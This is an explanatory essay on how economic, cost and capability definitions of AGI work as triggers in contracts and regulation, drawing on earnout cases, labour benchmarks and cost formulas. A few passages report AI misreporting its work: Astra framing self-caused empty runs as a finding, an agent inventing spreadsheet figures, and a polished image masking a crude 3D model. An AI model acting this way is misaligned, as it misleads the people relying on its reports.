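# Economic and capability definitions of AGI in contracts, laboratory commitments and regulation

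## What a definition of AGI decides when something is tied to it

Most researchers and companies would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. They disagree about which people, which tasks, how much better it must be, and at what price. The term started out among a small group of researchers with unfashionable ambitions. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that it has since steered trillions of dollars of investment. Its meaning has also shifted. Some older definitions were met several years ago, while others require faculties that today's systems still lack.

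The disagreement became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. No generally accepted test exists.

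In conversation, two people can disagree about whether Astra is AGI and keep their own meanings with little harm. The disagreement matters more when someone writes the word into a contract, a promise or a law as a trigger, meaning a condition that, once met, changes someone's rights or duties. There must then be a single answer on a particular date, and somebody loses money or freedom because of it. Each side therefore has a reason to prefer the reading that suits it.

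Even the meaning of an ordinary word in a contract can end up in court. In *Frigaliment Importing Co., Ltd., v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp*, Judge Friendly (1960) wrote, "The issue is, what is chicken?" The buyer said that "chicken" meant a young bird fit for broiling and frying, while the seller said that it meant any bird of the kind that met the contract's terms on weight and quality, including stewing chicken. "AGI" is a much vaguer term, and large sums have depended on it, most famously in the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* cites a report by the Information that Amazon's share of a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI could also depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI.

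### The five parts of a trigger

A trigger needs a quantity to measure, a threshold, someone who decides whether the quantity has reached it, rules about what evidence counts, and a consequence. For example, the buyer and seller of a company often disagree about how well it will do, so they settle on a lower price now and a further payment, called an earnout, if it does well.

Suppose the owner of a bakery chain sells it for $10 million, plus $2 million if the chain earns at least $3 million in the second year after the sale.

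| Part | In the bakery sale |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The chain's earnings in the second year |
| Threshold | $3 million |
| Who decides | The buyer's accountants, with an independent accountant to settle disputes |
| Evidence | The year's accounts, which the accountants draw up by a method fixed in the contract |
| Consequence | The buyer pays the seller $2 million |

Now suppose the chain is on course to earn $3.1 million. The buyer, who now runs the business, brings forward $150,000 of advertising from the third year. Earnings come to $2.95 million, so the seller gets nothing and the buyer saves $2 million.

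Buyers and sellers fight over this in real deals. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *M&A Earnouts, Risk Allocation, and Post-Closing Incentive Conflicts* (2026), Rahul Chhabra of the consultancy Charles River Associates writes that they usually dispute the timing of expenses, the date on which revenue counts, and the share of head-office costs that the buyer charges to its new business. Accepted accounting rules allow many of these choices. If the seller's managers stay on, the incentive reverses, and the buyer may accuse them of hitting the short-term figure at the expense of the firm's long-term value. Companies still use earnouts. Chhabra found that in private-company deals from 2020 to 2025 that included an earnout, it made up about a quarter of the total value.

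In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court showed how literally a court may read a trigger. Johnson & Johnson had bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion in 2019, and had agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more if the business reached ten milestones. The first milestone for one robot required US regulatory approval by the 510(k) route, which is for devices similar to ones already on the market. The regulator then insisted on a different route, for novel devices. A lower court treated approval by the new route as good enough in principle, but the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper and colleagues, 2026) explains that the court would not write the change into the contract because the parties could have foreseen it and done so themselves. Johnson & Johnson still lost most of the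 case, because it had also promised a certain level of effort towards the later milestones and had fallen short. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that acted for the sellers, put the final judgment at about $811 million.

Parties can tie a contract term to a regulatory approval, which either happens or does not, but to tie one to AGI they must first agree on what to measure. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) observes that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. He also recommends that anyone adopting a definition check who wrote it, who certifies that a system has met it, and who may revise it.

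The rules on evidence can by themselves determine whether a system counts as AGI. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the aims and rules of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. If a contract had set the threshold at 90%, whether Astra met it would have depended on which set-up the contract specified.

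### Four kinds of definition

Proposals for the quantity and the threshold mostly fall into four kinds.

- A labour-substitution definition goes by the share of paid human work that a system could do as well as people or better. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- A cost-based definition also requires the system to do the work at or below the cost of a human worker. Expert surveys, as Aguilera Briones reports, have asked when unaided machines will accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers".
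- A revenue or profit threshold is a stated sum that a system or company must earn, or be able to earn. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites leaked documents that reportedly show Microsoft and OpenAI using a figure of $100 billion.
- A capability definition goes by abilities shown on tests, whatever the system earns or replaces. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, and scored the model GPT-5 at 57% on a scale where 100% is AGI.

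The same system can meet some of the four definitions and fail others. A system might do 60% of all paid work better than people do, cost twice as much as they do, earn its maker $5 billion a year and be unable to remember anything it learned last week. It would meet the Charter's definition if "most" means more than half and the system works autonomously. It would be too expensive for a cost-based definition and fall $95 billion short of the reported profit figure. It would also fail the test of Hendrycks and colleagues, which includes long-term memory storage as one of its ten areas. A program that only chooses advertisements and earns $100 billion would pass a test based only on profit but fail the other three.

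Small differences in wording also matter within each kind of definition. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has said that AGI often means AI that can match human performance at all tasks. *Pathways to AGI* sets this beside OpenAI's wording, which requires AI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Matching humans is easier than outperforming them, but "all tasks" is a far harder condition than "most economically valuable work", so an AI system could satisfy either description without satisfying the other.

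### Why AI companies adopted economic wording

OpenAI gave no reason in the Charter for defining AGI by economically valuable work, but the definition avoids the old argument about what thinking is, which a promise tied to "thinking" or "understanding" would raise. Turing avoided the same argument in 1950 by replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. In a 2005 passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's test with an "employment test", which a program would pass by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do. Suleyman's *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* proposed testing whether AI can make money instead.

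Economic definitions also draw attention to AGI's effects, and much of the public interest in AGI concerns what will happen to work. Aguilera Briones regards this as the best argument for the economic approach, but he objects that economic value is not a property of a mind. A machine can displace a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's thinking, and it can match human thinking in areas where nobody pays for the work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) criticizes such definitions for reducing scientific and social questions to economic measures.

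How much these objections matter depends on what the definition triggers. An economic measure is close to what the parties care about when the consequence concerns pay or jobs. But when the consequence concerns danger, earnings and job losses are only a proxy, because a system might become dangerous before it earns much or replaces many people.

### Work that AI could do and work that it does

Potential substitution is work that AI could do, while realised substitution is work that employers have handed to it. An insurer might employ 1,000 claims handlers and find that an AI system could do the work of 700 of them. A year later it has replaced only 50, because its old software does not connect to the new system, some decisions legally need a human signature, and managers are wary. A trigger set at "half of claims handling" has been met if it refers to potential substitution, but not if it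 refers to realised substitution, which is only 5%.

OpenAI's phrase "outperform humans" most naturally refers to what a system could do rather than how widely it is used, though the Charter does not settle the point. Aguilera Briones describes a more explicit threshold, common in forecasting and work on risk. It is met when automating more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025 is feasible, even if employers have not adopted the automation.

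Both versions are hard to verify. Realised substitution eventually shows up in payrolls and employment statistics, but recessions, wages and regulation also affect those figures. Potential substitution can come much earlier, but someone has to judge it from trials that resemble real jobs, and Aguilera Briones notes that feasibility is hard to settle without deployment. The parties may therefore have to choose between an earlier answer they will dispute and a later one that is easier to check.

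### Firing too early and too late

A trigger can fire before the event it is meant to track, or fail to fire after it, and the two errors usually harm different people.

| What follows from AGI | If the trigger fires too early | If it fires too late |
|---|---|---|
| A licence to use a developer's technology ends | The licensee loses technology that it has paid for | The developer goes on handing over technology that it meant to keep |
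| A company stops competing and helps a rival | The company gives up its position for a rival that was not close | The race goes on, and the public shares the risk |
| A developer must take extra safety measures | The developer pays for precautions that it did not yet need, and customers wait | People outside the company suffer the harm |
| A government starts supporting displaced workers | Taxpayers fund payments that few people need | Workers lose wages and get no help |

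A little arithmetic shows why the right threshold depends on the consequence. Let *p* be the probability that a system has really crossed the line. Let *E* be the cost of acting when it has not, and *L* the cost of failing to act when it has. Acting is the cheaper choice on average when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *E*, which is the same as

*p* > *E* / (*E* + *L*).

If acting too early and acting too late are equally harmful, it makes sense to act once AGI is more likely than not to have arrived. If acting too late is nine times as harmful, it makes sense to act once the probability exceeds 10%. Aguilera Briones makes the same point, arguing that false alarms can reasonably be accepted in a definition meant to trigger protective action, but not in one meant to settle a public claim that AGI has arrived. A definition that suits a licence may therefore be a bad one for a safety rule.

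The formula applies only if whoever sets the threshold cares about both *E* and *L*. A company that bears all of *E* but only a small part of *L* will want to be nearly certain before it acts.

### Goodhart's law

These costs also give people a reason to interfere with the measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the general point in a 1975 article on monetary policy, and its best-known form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a standard example, officials judged English schools by how many pupils got at least a grade C in their exams at 16, and schools concentrated on the pupils on the border between C and D. The figure could rise without much benefit to pupils further from that border.

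Gaming an AGI definition means changing the measurement or the declaration without changing what the measurement is meant to track. The bakery's buyer gamed the measurement. A party to an AGI trigger could do so by choosing the tasks after seeing what its system does well, a weakness that Aguilera Briones finds in definitions based on outperforming people at an open-ended set of tasks. A developer that wanted to stay below a revenue threshold could also delay a product, which would hold revenue down without making its model less capable.

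The declaration is even easier to game. If the party that decides whether AGI has been reached also benefits from the decision, it can announce AGI early or keep denying it, and a vague definition makes either hard to challenge. Having independent experts decide solves much of this problem. It does less to prevent gaming of the measurement, because the experts may have to rely on tests and accounts that the developer supplies.

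## Defining AGI by the share of human work it could do

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". To apply this test, someone would have to list the work that people do, mark the parts that AI does better, and check whether those parts add up to more than half. The Charter does not say how to do any of these steps, and the choices can change the answer by a wide margin.

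### OpenAI's wording, term by term

"Highly autonomous" excludes software that only helps a person work faster, but hardly any human worker is fully autonomous either. A junior lawyer takes instructions, and a partner reads the draft. An AI system might draft a contract that would have taken a lawyer three hours, leaving the lawyer to spend ten minutes checking it. This removes 94% of the labour, yet a strict reader could still deny that the system works autonomously. A fairer rule would allow the system as much supervision as a person in the same job gets.

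"Outperform humans" leaves open which humans. The average adult cannot perform surgery at all, so a machine that beats the average adult at surgery may still be a terrible surgeon. It makes more sense to compare the system with people who do the work for a living, but they vary too, and a system might beat the typical translator while losing to the best ones. The word "outperform" also seems to rule out a draw, although the main tests of AI on paid work count a draw as a success. And a system can be better in one respect and worse in another. An AI bookkeeper might be faster and tidier than a human one but invent an invoice once a month. (Price is a further respect, which cost-based definitions treat separately.)

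"Economically valuable work" most naturally means work that somebody pays for. This reading includes a nursery worker's childcare but not a parent's, even if they do the same things. Parents' childcare could be included by pricing it at a nursery worker's wage, but that would add a great deal of physical and personal work to the total. Paid physical work such as building, nursing and cooking counts on either reading, because the Charter makes no exception for it. AI without robot bodies can therefore meet the definition only if desk work makes up more than half of the total.

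OpenAI has not always used this wording. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. A system that reasoned better than any person but could not do physical work, such as laying bricks or lifting patients, might meet that description without meeting the Charter's definition.

### Tasks and whole jobs

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, the article that set out his employment test, Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. That is an easier standard than the OpenAI Charter's "outperform". But Nilsson was stricter in wanting general-purpose systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than special-purpose programs built for one job each. The Charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so a thousand narrow programs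 that each beat people at one job could satisfy its wording, though few people would call any of them AGI.

Nilsson counted jobs, while the Charter refers to work, which could also be divided into tasks. Surveys by the research group AI Impacts suggest that the choice of unit matters a great deal. The group asked some AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The combined forecasts gave machines an even chance of being able to do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. The 2016 survey had produced a similar gap, with dates of about 2061 and 2138.

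The gap is hard to justify because occupations seem to be made of tasks, and if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, it is not obvious what work would remain for people. Slow adoption cannot explain the difference, since Grace and colleagues told respondents in both questions to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. They did not know the cause, but the order of the questions may explain some of it. Before asking about all occupations, they asked about particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, and invited respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. "Task" may also bring to mind something short and well specified, while "occupation" suggests responsibility, judgement and dealing with other people.

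AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, and both dates may now look much too late. But the 69-year gap between them is still a warning to anyone drafting a trigger, because the experts were responding to two phrases that seem to describe nearly the same event.

### Most of what, and in which year?

Once the parties have a list of tasks, they need to weight them. Let *aᵢ* be 1 if the system outperforms people at task *i* and 0 if it does not, and let *wᵢ* be the weight of that task. The system's share of human work is then

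*S* = (sum of *aᵢ* × *wᵢ*) / (sum of *wᵢ*),

and the system meets the definition if *S* is more than one half. The weights could be hours worked or wages paid, or every task could simply count once.

Suppose that desk work takes up 40% of working hours but earns 60% of wages. An AI system that outperforms people at all desk work and nothing else would meet a definition of AGI that requires outperforming them at most work if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours.

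Now suppose competition from AI cuts the price of desk work by 80%, while customers buy the same amount of it. Income from desk work falls from 60 units to 12. Other work still brings in 40, so total income falls from 100 to 52.

| Weights | Desk work | Other work | AI's share | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 40 | 60 | 40% | No |
| Wages before the price fall | 60 | 40 | 60% | Yes |
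| Income after the price fall | 12 | 40 | 23% | No |

The system has stopped being AGI, though it is no worse than before, because it made the work it is good at cheap. Economists call a closely related effect Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did two centuries ago, so as factories make other goods more cheaply, live music becomes expensive by comparison.

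Customers would probably buy more desk work if it were cheaper, which would offset part of the fall. But they would have to buy more than three times as much to bring desk work back above half of all income at the new price. If the weights include only wages paid to humans, extra demand might not offset the fall at all. Once employers had handed all desk work to AI, nobody would earn a wage from it. The system's share of the remaining human work would therefore peak just before the change the measure is supposed to detect, then fall to zero.

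The parties can avoid this by fixing a base year, much as statisticians measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods at two dates. If the weights date from before the price fall, the system in the example stays at 60% whatever happens to prices afterwards. The threshold that Aguilera Briones described is fixed in this way to the economic roles of 2025. The Charter does not specify a year, so one reader could use the economy of 2018, when OpenAI published it, and another could use the economy at the time someone claims to have built AGI.

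Fixed weights go out of date, however. Most Americans worked on farms in 1800, and by the weights of that year machines took over most of the country's work long ago. Nobody thinks that a combine harvester is AGI. (It is also not very autonomous.)

They also miss new tasks. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients were combining skills in new ways, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. If AI can do 55 of the 100 hours of work in a fixed basket, and the economy then adds 30 hours of new work that only people can do, AI still scores 55% on the old basket but can do only 42% of all work. Whether that should matter depends on the purpose. The parties to a licence may prefer the certainty of the old basket. A government planning support for workers has more reason to count the new tasks, because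 displaced workers might find jobs doing them.

A contract could fix the base year, set a date for revising it, and state that a trigger, once met, stays met. The last rule is useful even with fixed weights, because otherwise a company could regain rights it had just lost if the test were rescored.

### Attempts to measure it

No one has measured *S* for a whole economy. Several organisations have tested AI on samples of paid work, and the results of three of these tests differ widely.

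GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations that have large total wages and consist mostly of digital work. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of about 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared an AI's output with a human expert's without knowing which was which. On a public sample of 220 tasks, Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the first models tested, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

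The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on complete freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. The median project took a human 11.5 hours, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered, and the project counts as automated if the AI's work is at least as good.

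*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported a best score of 2.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* attributes some of the improvement to a better set-up, in which a second AI agent criticised the first agent's drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. Each project had a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a limit of 24 hours. Fable 5's first reported score was 16.1%, based on 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. 新智元 notes that Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all 22 remaining projects.

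Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested AI on its own staff's work. One of its researchers first gave AI agents tasks from his own job, and they failed every one. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, he argued for regularly testing AI on tasks that people really do at work. Epoch then assembled a larger set of its regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded AI output by the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

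In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A human researcher who did this would have to redo the work, so meeting many of the other requirements would not have helped much.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two score about the same on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. No model met the employee standard on any task.

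That result makes AI look slightly less capable than it is. Before publishing the October scores, Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such a task is sensible in a test meant to find out what AI still cannot do. But if testers remove each task that AI masters, the remaining tasks will always make AI look incapable, much as current wage weights do in the desk-work example.

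### Why the results disagree

GPT-5.2 matched or beat experts in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval but completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the tests and how the testers ran the model.

The kind of work partly explains the difference in results between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. GDPval includes many documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while the Remote Labor Index includes many 3D models, animations and audio projects, which require an agent to operate specialised software. Task length is a less convincing explanation, because the Center for AI Safety found that success on the index did not fall as the time a human needed went up. Current models finished some work in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music.

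The tests also differ in how much context their tasks involve. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test, APEX-Agents, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on all three to accompany practical usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to show that AI could take over a whole profession. An employee often has to find out what the task is, who knows the relevant facts and what their manager disliked about earlier work. Epoch's tasks include more of this, though they come from a single organisation with unusual work.

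The scoring also differs. Epoch's percentage is the share of requirements a model meets, while the Remote Labor Index counts only whole projects. Suppose a project has ten requirements, all of them essential, and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently. It will complete the whole project only about 1.3% of the time. With a 95% chance on each requirement, it will succeed about 60% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how a model could score 65% on one test and fail almost completely on another. It also suggests that the number of finished projects could rise very quickly as models go from meeting most requirements to meeting nearly all of them.

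None of these scores measures *S*, because all three tests leave out physical work and none is a representative sample of desk work. If the tests were representative of desk work, the wage weights from the desk-work example would convert GPT-5.4's 83% on GDPval to 49.8% of all work (83% of 60%), just short of "most", and Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index to 9.5%. AI in 2026 would be close to meeting OpenAI's definition by the first figure and far from it by the second. The second seems to fit "highly autonomous" better, because the index requires finished work that a client would accept.

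### What the definition does well

Labour-substitution definitions are worth keeping despite these difficulties. They make for a very broad test, and a developer would find it much harder to train a model for everything people do at work than for a known set of exam questions. Employers already have standards for acceptable work, and plenty of people can apply them. These definitions also expose weaknesses that exams miss. Hong and colleagues say their results may explain why AI has had less economic impact than its benchmark scores would suggest, because output that meets two-thirds of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the rest.

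A contract could also define AGI much more exactly than OpenAI did. For example, it could say that AGI exists when AI systems do tasks that accounted for more than half of all US wages in 2025. The systems would have to do them at least as well as the median person in the occupation, with no more supervision than an employee would get. Independent experts would judge a random sample of the tasks without knowing whether a person or an AI had done them. This testing would be slow and expensive, but a court could apply the definition.

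### How parties could game it

The easiest way to manipulate the share is to choose which tasks count. Imagine a list of 100 equally weighted tasks, of which AI outperforms people at 45. A company that wants to declare AGI could argue that 15 of the tasks its system fails are obsolete or too hard to grade. Removing them would raise the score to 45 out of 85, or 53%, without any change to the system. A company that wants to avoid the declaration could add tasks that only people can do.

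*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) rejects selecting fields by their share of GDP, because AI's impact is very uneven across the economy. Its test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection is reasonable for comparing the best models, but it would bias a test of whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work.

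Excluding physical work has the largest effect. In the desk-work example, it would raise the system's score from 40% of hours to 100%. The Charter's wording does not limit AGI to thinking, though a developer could defend the exclusion on that ground and many people would agree. The parties should settle whether physical work counts before anyone knows whom the answer will favour.

A company could also pick weak human comparators, such as novices or people working against an unrealistic deadline. Even an honest choice of comparator can determine whether a model counts as being "as good as a human". Hong found that two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre but did not meet the standard for Epoch's employees.

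The score also depends on the grader. To save money, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. When applied to newer models, it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, nearly three times the human graders' figure, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, more than twice theirs. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and malformed, which a grader could notice only by opening the 3D file.

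A definition based on realised substitution also allows a party to attribute ordinary layoffs to AI. A firm that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Suppose an insurer with 1,000 claims handlers dismisses 200 of them and credits AI. If the number of claims has also fallen by a fifth, the layoffs are not evidence that AI replaced anyone. If the number of claims is unchanged and software now settles a fifth of them without human help, the insurer's explanation is probably right. A trigger based on realised substitution should therefore require records of who or what did the work, because a company's stated reason for a layoff is weak evidence.

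## Defining AGI by the cost of a task

A labour-substitution definition sets no limit on price. An AI system that did bookkeeping better than any bookkeeper would count in full even if its computing cost $5,000 an hour, a hundred times what a bookkeeper might earn. No employer would buy it, and a cost-based definition would exclude it. The AI Impacts surveys included a cost condition, and Google DeepMind's safety framework has one in a threshold for automated AI research.

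The condition makes sense for questions about jobs but much less for questions about danger. Suppose an AI system can break into a bank's network as well as a security expert who charges $100 an hour, but costs $10,000 an hour to run. Banks will keep hiring the expert. A criminal group that expects to steal $20 million could still pay for 200 hours of the system, and might prefer it to recruiting people who could inform on the group.

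### The cost of an accepted result

AI developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, but an employer needs to know the cost of a finished piece of work that it can use. That cost includes failed attempts, which are common, and paying someone to check the output.

Let *c* be the computing cost of one attempt, *k* the cost of a person's time to check it, and *r* the probability that the checker accepts it. The first attempt always happens. A second is necessary with probability 1 − *r*, a third with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. If the attempts are independent, the expected number is

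1 + (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + … = 1 / *r*.

Each attempt costs *c* + *k*, so an accepted result costs (*c* + *k*) / *r* on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression without the checking cost *k*.

Checkers also miss things. Let *q* be the probability that an accepted result contains an error nobody catches, and *D* the loss that the error causes. Then

cost of an accepted result = (*c* + *k*) / *r* + *q* × *D*,

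and the AI system meets the cost condition if this is no more than the worker's wage times the hours the job takes.

Suppose a person needs four hours at $50 an hour, or $200. The AI system costs $10 per attempt and succeeds half the time.

| Case | Checking per attempt | Expected loss from uncaught errors | Cost of an accepted result | Does AI meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick checking | $25 | $0 | $70 | Yes |
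| Slow checking | $100 | $0 | $220 | No |
| No allowance for checking | $0 | $0 | $20 | Yes |
| Quick checking, with a 5% chance of an uncaught $3,000 error | $25 | $150 | $220 | No |

The computing cost is $10 in every row, so a developer's price list alone would not show whether this system is AGI. The formula also leaves out the time a user spends describing the job, which *Work Agents* (2026) counts as part of the cost of use.

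The comparison also leaves out some of the cost of human work. People make mistakes, and their managers check their work, so a fair test would apply the same formula to them. Employers pay for benefits as well as wages. *AlphaEval* (2026) multiplies American wages by 1.3 to allow for benefits when it estimates what it would cost to have people do the tasks in a test of AI agents. The same adjustment would raise the worker's cost from $200 to $260, and the AI system would then meet the condition in all four rows.

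### When attempts are not independent

A model that fails because it cannot read a scanned invoice will probably fail again on the next attempt, so estimating costs from an average success rate can make them look too low. Suppose half the jobs are easy, with a 90% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. At $35 per attempt, including quick checking, an easy job costs about $39 and a hard one $350, for an average of $194. If every job had the same 50% chance of success, the average would be $70.

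A sensible employer would let the AI system attempt each job once and give the failures to a person, rather than keep retrying. The average cost would be $35 plus half of $200, or $135. That is less than the $200 a person costs per job, but the employer would still need the person. A definition should therefore specify whether AI may hand its failures to people, since a system that saves money only with human backup has not taken over the job.

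### AI and people on the same work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies nearly the same formula to the 220 public tasks in OpenAI's test of professional work. An expert took an average of 404 minutes per task, worth $361 at median wages, and reviewing a model's output took 109 minutes, worth $86. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert on computing cost alone, but it matched the experts' standard only 39% of the time. If the expert reviewed each attempt and asked for another until one was good enough, a task cost about $222, which is 1.63 times cheaper than the expert working alone. By the same method, GPT-4o cost nearly twice as much as the expert, although it was over 5,000 times cheaper on computing cost alone.

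These figures are out of date. If review still costs $86 and each attempt uses as much as $10 of computing, an accepted result at GPT-5.4's 83% would cost about $116, less than a third of the expert's $361. Nearly all of the $116 would pay for the reviewer's time.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate leaves out the worst errors. Graders marked about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT-5's saving was about $139 per task, so if one in a hundred accepted results contained a catastrophic error, an average loss of $13,900 per error would cancel the saving. The comparison is also biased against AI in one respect, because it omits the cost of reviewing experts' work and the cost of experts' mistakes.

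*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) also found a wide gap on computing cost alone. Human workers charged $24.79 per task on average, while agents built on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 cost $0.94 and $2.39. The agents had success rates 32.5–49.5% lower than people's, and one that could not read a set of bills made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet. A hurried checker can easily miss an error like that. In the same study, people who handed whole tasks to AI were 17.7% slower than people who worked without it, partly because they had to check and correct the output.

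Employers can reduce checking by using an agent's stated confidence to choose which results a person reviews. The saving then depends on how well the agent recognises its own mistakes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right by itself and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To raise the combined accuracy of AI and clinicians to 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Even then, nearly a quarter of the audits would be wrong, which a hospital might not accept however low the price.

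In routine office work, errors can already cost more than computing. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) gave 24 models 690 workplace tasks. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% at 36 cents per task, and did something harmful, such as emailing the wrong person, in 1.9% of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 95.5% at 8 cents per task, with harmful actions in 2.9%. Using Fable 5 instead costs $28 more per hundred tasks and prevents about one harmful action, so it is worth the extra money if the average harmful action costs more than $28.

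### Able but expensive, cheap but unable

ARC Prize reports cost next to score because, as its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* puts it, "True intelligence isn't just about solving problems, but solving them efficiently". In its tests, some systems clearly meet a capability condition but fail a cost condition, and others do the reverse.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. The table of public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* adds up to 145 solutions in 342 plays, or 42%, which puts the human cost at about $35 per solved game. The public games are easier than the ones in Astra's run, so the human cost for those games is probably somewhat higher. Astra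 still cost several times as much as people did, and perhaps ten times as much.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". At its highest effort setting, Astra was more efficient than people in moves, using fewer than the median player on 96% of levels, but less efficient in dollars. ARC Prize also estimated that the energy a player's brain uses would cost 0.067 cents per game as electricity, and by that measure Astra is far less efficient. But employers have to pay wages, so the wage is the right comparison for a definition about jobs.

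On the older ARC-AGI-2 test, by contrast, a program could be much cheaper than a person and still fail most tasks. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC AGI 2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* gives a human cost of $17 per task. The best entry in the competition described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) cost only 20 cents per task but solved just 24% of them. That is 83 cents per solved task, but running the program again would probably not have solved most of the rest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry a year later solved 91.25%.

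### How fast the cost is falling

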